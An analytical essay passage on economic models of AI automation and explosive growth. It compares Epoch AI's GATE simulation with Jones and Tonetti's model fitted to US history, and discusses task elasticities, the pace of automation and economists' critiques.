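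The value of f can also change. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on the remaining human tasks, which makes automating those tasks more profitable. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, therefore expects strong incentives to direct innovation at these bottlenecks. Chad Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more cautious. He expects the large gains to arrive late, because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these tasks. The two views are compatible, since a strong incentive to automate a task doesn't determine how long automating it will take. Laws could also keep f high, for example by requiring human supervision of AI in hospitals and courts.

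Some tasks might stay human because customers want a person to do them. Computers play better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch human tournaments, and many might also want a human therapist or teacher. Benjamin Jones doubts that full automation is close, partly because people would have to want robots to serve them in virtually everything.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same formula to this preference, with consumer goods in place of tasks. They consider f = 5% to 10% and σ = 0.7 realistic, and conclude that output could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold. They offer no measurements for either value, and the result again relies on nearly unlimited AI. With f = 10% and ρ = −0.4, the formula gives a rise of about 3,200-fold. If AI does only 100 times as much automated work, output rises about 70-fold, and a 1,000-fold rise in output requires 10,000 times as much automated work.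 Still, a 70-fold rise would allow 16 years of explosive growth, so the preference would have to cover much more than a tenth of the economy to rule out explosive growth.

Davidson doubts that everyone would share the preference for human services. A single group happy to buy from machines could grow explosively and eventually dominate world output. He also notes that in Aghion and colleagues' model, the share of spending on human services would approach 100%, so governments would have to let the share going to automated weapons and control of resources shrink toward zero. If they instead spent a fixed share of output on these, that part of the economy would behave as if σ were one, and explosive growth would be possible if the share were large enough. These are good reasons to doubt that taste alone would stop growth, although the resulting growth might consist largely of weapons and machines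 that do little for most people's standard of living.

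## Two simulations with complementary tasks and different results

The partial-automation formula compares output before and after AI takes over some tasks, but leaves out how long the change takes. *GATE* simulates the change year by year for the world economy, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, does the same for the United States. Tasks are gross complements in both models, but their results differ widely. On *GATE*'s default path, world output grows by 23% in 2027, a figure that the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss in Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, US income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant 2% growth rate.

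### From investment to output in GATE

In *GATE*, a planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment. The planner can buy computing hardware, pay for research on hardware or software, or add to other capital such as buildings. Spending on computing raises the supply of "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for software efficiency. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, whereas better hardware helps only once somebody buys the new chips. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks this difference is important for growth and knows of no earlier model that includes it.

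The planner uses some of the effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Let C be the effective compute behind the most capable system, T the amount that would automate every task, and β₀ the share of tasks that machines already do at the start. The automated share is then

β = β₀ + (1 − β₀)[1 − log₁₀(T/C)/d]

where d is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where automation starts to spread and the point where it is complete. Before that range β stays at β₀, and beyond it β is 1. If β₀ is 10% and d is 4, for example, a system trained with a hundredth of T can do 55% of tasks, one trained with a tenth of T can do 77.5%, and one trained with T can do everything. Each tenfold increase automates the same share of all tasks, so it removes a growing fraction of the ones that people still do. Going from 55% to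 77.5% halves the human tasks, and the next tenfold increase eliminates them.

A system that is slightly too small for a task can still do it by using more computation each time, up to a limit. Larger systems therefore cost more to train but less to run on hard tasks. The compute left over for running AI determines the number of digital workers on each automated task, and a CES function combines all the tasks into one "labor composite":

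N = [∫(L_i + D_i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

L_i and D_i are the human and digital workers on task i. The default ρ is −0.65 (σ of about 0.61), based on the estimates for capital and labor. A Cobb–Douglas function then combines the composite with ordinary capital and a fixed factor such as land. Part of the output goes back into chips, research and other capital, and the cycle repeats. Adjustment costs slow this cycle by making it expensive to add capital quickly.

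Users can choose between two settings for displaced workers. By default, these workers move immediately to tasks that AI cannot yet do. In the alternative, each worker can only ever do one task and stops working permanently when AI takes it over. Epoch AI considers free movement a relatively aggressive assumption and no movement an extremely conservative one. With AI infinitely productive at half of all tasks, the labor composite would be 5.8 times its level without automation if all displaced workers moved, and 2.9 times if they stopped working. Total output would rise by less, because capital and land would not immediately rise with the composite.

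The choice of ρ matters a lot at this stage, changing the 5.8 to anything from 2.3 to about 60 across the range that users can select. But once training compute reaches T, no human tasks remain to limit output, so ρ has little effect on growth. Its effect on the whole path therefore depends on how long the economy spends between partial and full automation.

Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results should not be read as its forecasts. The results depend on the chosen assumptions, and Epoch AI considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. The program can also fail to find the planner's best path for some settings, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and check whether it persists.

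### A simulation fitted to US history

Jones and Tonetti first examine how automation has affected US growth since 1950. They use the same kind of task structure as *GATE*, with σ at 0.3. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving at the task faster than people would have.

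This gives a simple way to divide up the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more capital and more labor do not explain:

TFP growth = b + s × m

Here m is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, s is capital's share of income, and b is everything else, including people getting better at their work. To estimate b, Jones and Tonetti use the fact that automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, the effective productivity of labor rises by at least x/(1 − σ), provided that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labor costs. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, effective labor productivity grew by 2.3% a year and x was 1.7%. Concentration accounts for at least 2.4% a year, so b is at most about −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital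 earned 35% of income, so m is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. In computer manufacturing, m is at least 9.5 points.

No statistical agency measures x, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. By this estimate, the automated share of private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true x is half as large, the lower bound on m for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

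With the original x, Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvement in machines would hardly have mattered. With σ at 0.1, the figure is 57%. In both cases, past growth came largely from using better machines on more tasks.

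The projections of future growth add research. A fixed share of output pays for new ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and, with it, research spending. Φ (phi) measures the strength of this loop. When total output rises by 1%, the extra research and capital eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above one, each round of increases is larger than the last and growth explodes.

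For private business, Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95, which implies that growth very slowly approaches 19% a year. A small error could put Φ above one, in which case growth would eventually explode. Their formula uses a long-run capital share of 36%, but σ and the other parameters in their March 2026 draft imply 41%, which would raise Φ to about 1.14. Growth would still not explode soon, since their January draft also had a Φ above one and the gain by 2060 was modest.

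The often-cited gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, relative to a path with constant growth, come from that January draft. The later versions have slightly different figures.

| Version (2026) | σ between tasks | Gain by 2040 | Gain by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 0.5 | 4% | 19% |
| March draft | 0.3 | 3% | 13% |
| Jones's slides, May | Apparently 0.2 | 4% | 15% |

The σ in the last row comes from Bayesian Investor, who describes a version of the paper whose fastest scenario matches Jones's slides. So the revised paper still includes the 4% figure but no longer the 19%, though its conclusion has barely changed.

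Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another 19% figure, unrelated to 2060. It summarizes an article by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, assumed to be half of all inputs, and GDP rises by that amount. The formula without labor reallocation gives exactly the same result when σ is 0.2, which means that displaced workers contribute nothing. If they all moved to the remaining work and were as productive as the people already doing it, output would rise about 2.4-fold.

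Even Jones and Tonetti's model allows explosive growth within a few decades if machines improve fast enough. In one scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March draft, growth in this scenario starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is near 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides, which call this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040.

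### Which inputs drive the gap

The table compares *GATE*'s defaults with Jones and Tonetti's March draft.

| Input | *GATE* | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| Automated share at the start | About 10% | 81% |
| Pace of automation | Depends on growth in training compute | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, rising slowly; about 4% in the computer scenario |
| Are all tasks eventually automated? | Yes, once training compute reaches T | Three cases: all; all but 3%; all only in the limit |
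| Productivity on automated tasks | Rises with the number and efficiency of chips and with software | Rises 3.6 points a year faster than people's; 9.5 in the computer scenario |
| Investment | The planner chooses | 20% of output, plus a fixed share for research |

The two starting shares are not comparable because Jones and Tonetti count tasks that people did decades ago and machines do now, while Epoch AI picks the share at which the model's spending on computing matches actual spending.

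To see how much σ contributes, suppose that AI is infinitely productive at automated tasks and displaced workers can move freely to other tasks. If firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2.5% a year with σ at 0.3 and 4.4% with σ at 0.61. Adopting *GATE*'s elasticity therefore closes about 2 percentage points of the gap of more than 20. To reach 23% growth, firms would have to automate about 8% of the remaining tasks a year with σ at 0.61, or nearly 14% with σ at 0.3. Automating 8% a year with σ at 0.3 would give growth of about 12%. Most of the gap comes from the pace of automation, although a higher σ adds more to growth when automation is fast.

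Jones and Tonetti's own scenarios lead to the same conclusion. With σ and the saving rate unchanged, moving from the private-business pace to the computer pace raises growth in 2040 from 2.2% to 9.6%. Their revisions cut σ by more than half, but the gain by 2060 stayed between 13% and 19%. This stability should be interpreted with some care because they refit the model to the same history each time. A higher σ implies that automation played a larger role in past growth, which changes the other estimates. In the January draft, with σ at 0.5, m was 6.2 points instead of 3.6.

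The productivity of automated work differs even more between the models. According to Golub, *GATE* assumes that software efficiency doubles about every 16 months, which would let the same chips run 68% more digital workers each year. If machine productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, it takes about 19 years to double relative to human productivity. With a lead of 9.5 points, it takes about 7 years. Cheap digital workers cannot remove a bottleneck by themselves, but they make it much more accurate to treat the productivity of automated work as infinite.

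At the historical pace, whether AI eventually automates every task matters little for decades. Jones and Tonetti's three cases end in explosive growth, slow growth or something in between, but income per person follows almost the same path in all three for the next 75 years. In *GATE*, full automation matters much sooner because training compute can reach T within the period that users care about. The planner also anticipates full automation and can raise investment well above 20% in advance. This must widen the gap between the two simulations' results, by an amount that depends on the adjustment costs.

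Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links, and Bayesian Investor blames the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulation almost entirely on its low σ. The comparison with *GATE*, which also has weak links, suggests that both overstate the point. Bayesian Investor is more convincing on timing. He expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and he reads the slow scenario as putting this in the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference explains nearly all of his disagreement about growth. He also points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But a faster pace has weaker support in data. Jones and Tonetti at least estimate their pace, however roughly, while the pace in *GATE* depends on a threshold T that nobody has observed.

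### Economists' objections to GATE

Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of growth as high as 23% in 2027 at around one in a thousand. On average, every part of the world economy would have to grow that fast, as Benzell says in Empiricrafting, including mining by hand in Africa and low-paid cleaning in India. Epoch AI's statement that the path is not a forecast answers part of this. It doesn't answer their complaint that the curve linking compute to automation is essentially made up, which is more serious because the pace of automation drives the result. (Benzell also says he has no idea where the 10% starting share comes from, but *GATE* does explain it.)

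They also object to using a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Cutting hair is essential to a barber's work, whereas a podcast is still good without a transcript. Benzell would not know how to estimate the elasticity between trimming hedges and driving a bus. Fradkin adds that the podcast probably wouldn't have a transcript without automatic transcription, so automating that task saved almost no labor. The objection applies equally to Jones and Tonetti and to most economists who use task models. Allowing the elasticity to vary would make forecast growth faster if people can easily do without the tasks left to humans, and slower if those tasks are as essential as cutting hair.

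Golub's review for Epoch AI is more favorable. He recommends publication and praises the model for including bottlenecks, which he says many technology leaders don't take seriously. But he objects that the model holds ρ constant, even though the relation between people and AI will change. AI that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a more capable system might later supervise that professional or take over the job. He cites work by Ide and Talamàs on how these relations evolve, and suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if ρ varied over time or across the economy.

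Part of that change is already in the model. While AI does only the routine tasks, it raises the value of the professional's remaining tasks, but once it can do those too, it competes with the professional directly. A fixed ρ rules out a change in how well tasks replace one another, for example because AI lets firms redesign a product so that it no longer needs a particular human step. The effect could be large. With 10% of tasks still human and workers free to move, infinitely productive AI would raise the labor composite about 350-fold at *GATE*'s default σ and 27-fold if σ had fallen to 0.3 by then. If σ had risen above one, the increase would have no limit. Golub does not predict which way σ would move, and he doesn't ask Epoch AI to add a changing ρ to this version.

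His other objection is to calling labor accumulable. He argues that firms accumulate algorithms and the machines that run them, while a digital worker is just a running copy of a program that someone can switch on or off. This is a fair correction to the language, but it doesn't change the results. *GATE* already calculates the number of digital workers from the stock of chips and the efficiency of software, so its equations would be the same under either description.

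Epoch AI lists further limits of *GATE*, and they don't all bias growth the same way. The model has no technical progress outside AI, which makes its growth too low. It also has no new tasks, and it ranks tasks only by how much computing they need, without treating manual work separately. Human bottlenecks would last longer than in the simulation if robots lag behind office software, or if AI creates new work that only people can do. Golub gives the example of taking part in trials of drugs that AI develops. Jones and Tonetti also fix the list of tasks, but they let firms invent new procedures for old tasks, such as tilling soil with a GPS-guided tractor instead of an ox.

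The effect of assuming a single planner is harder to judge. A planner avoids the market failures that lead real firms to underinvest in research, though an optional add-on restores some of this underinvestment. By default, the planner also knows exactly how much compute full automation requires. Another add-on makes investors uncertain about this and lets them learn over time, which would probably slow investment. Golub points out that firms could also invest too much, because they may race for a monopoly and ignore the harm AI does to others. He would like Epoch AI to test how taxes and subsidies change the path, since small changes in the return on investment can shift the timing of automation considerably.
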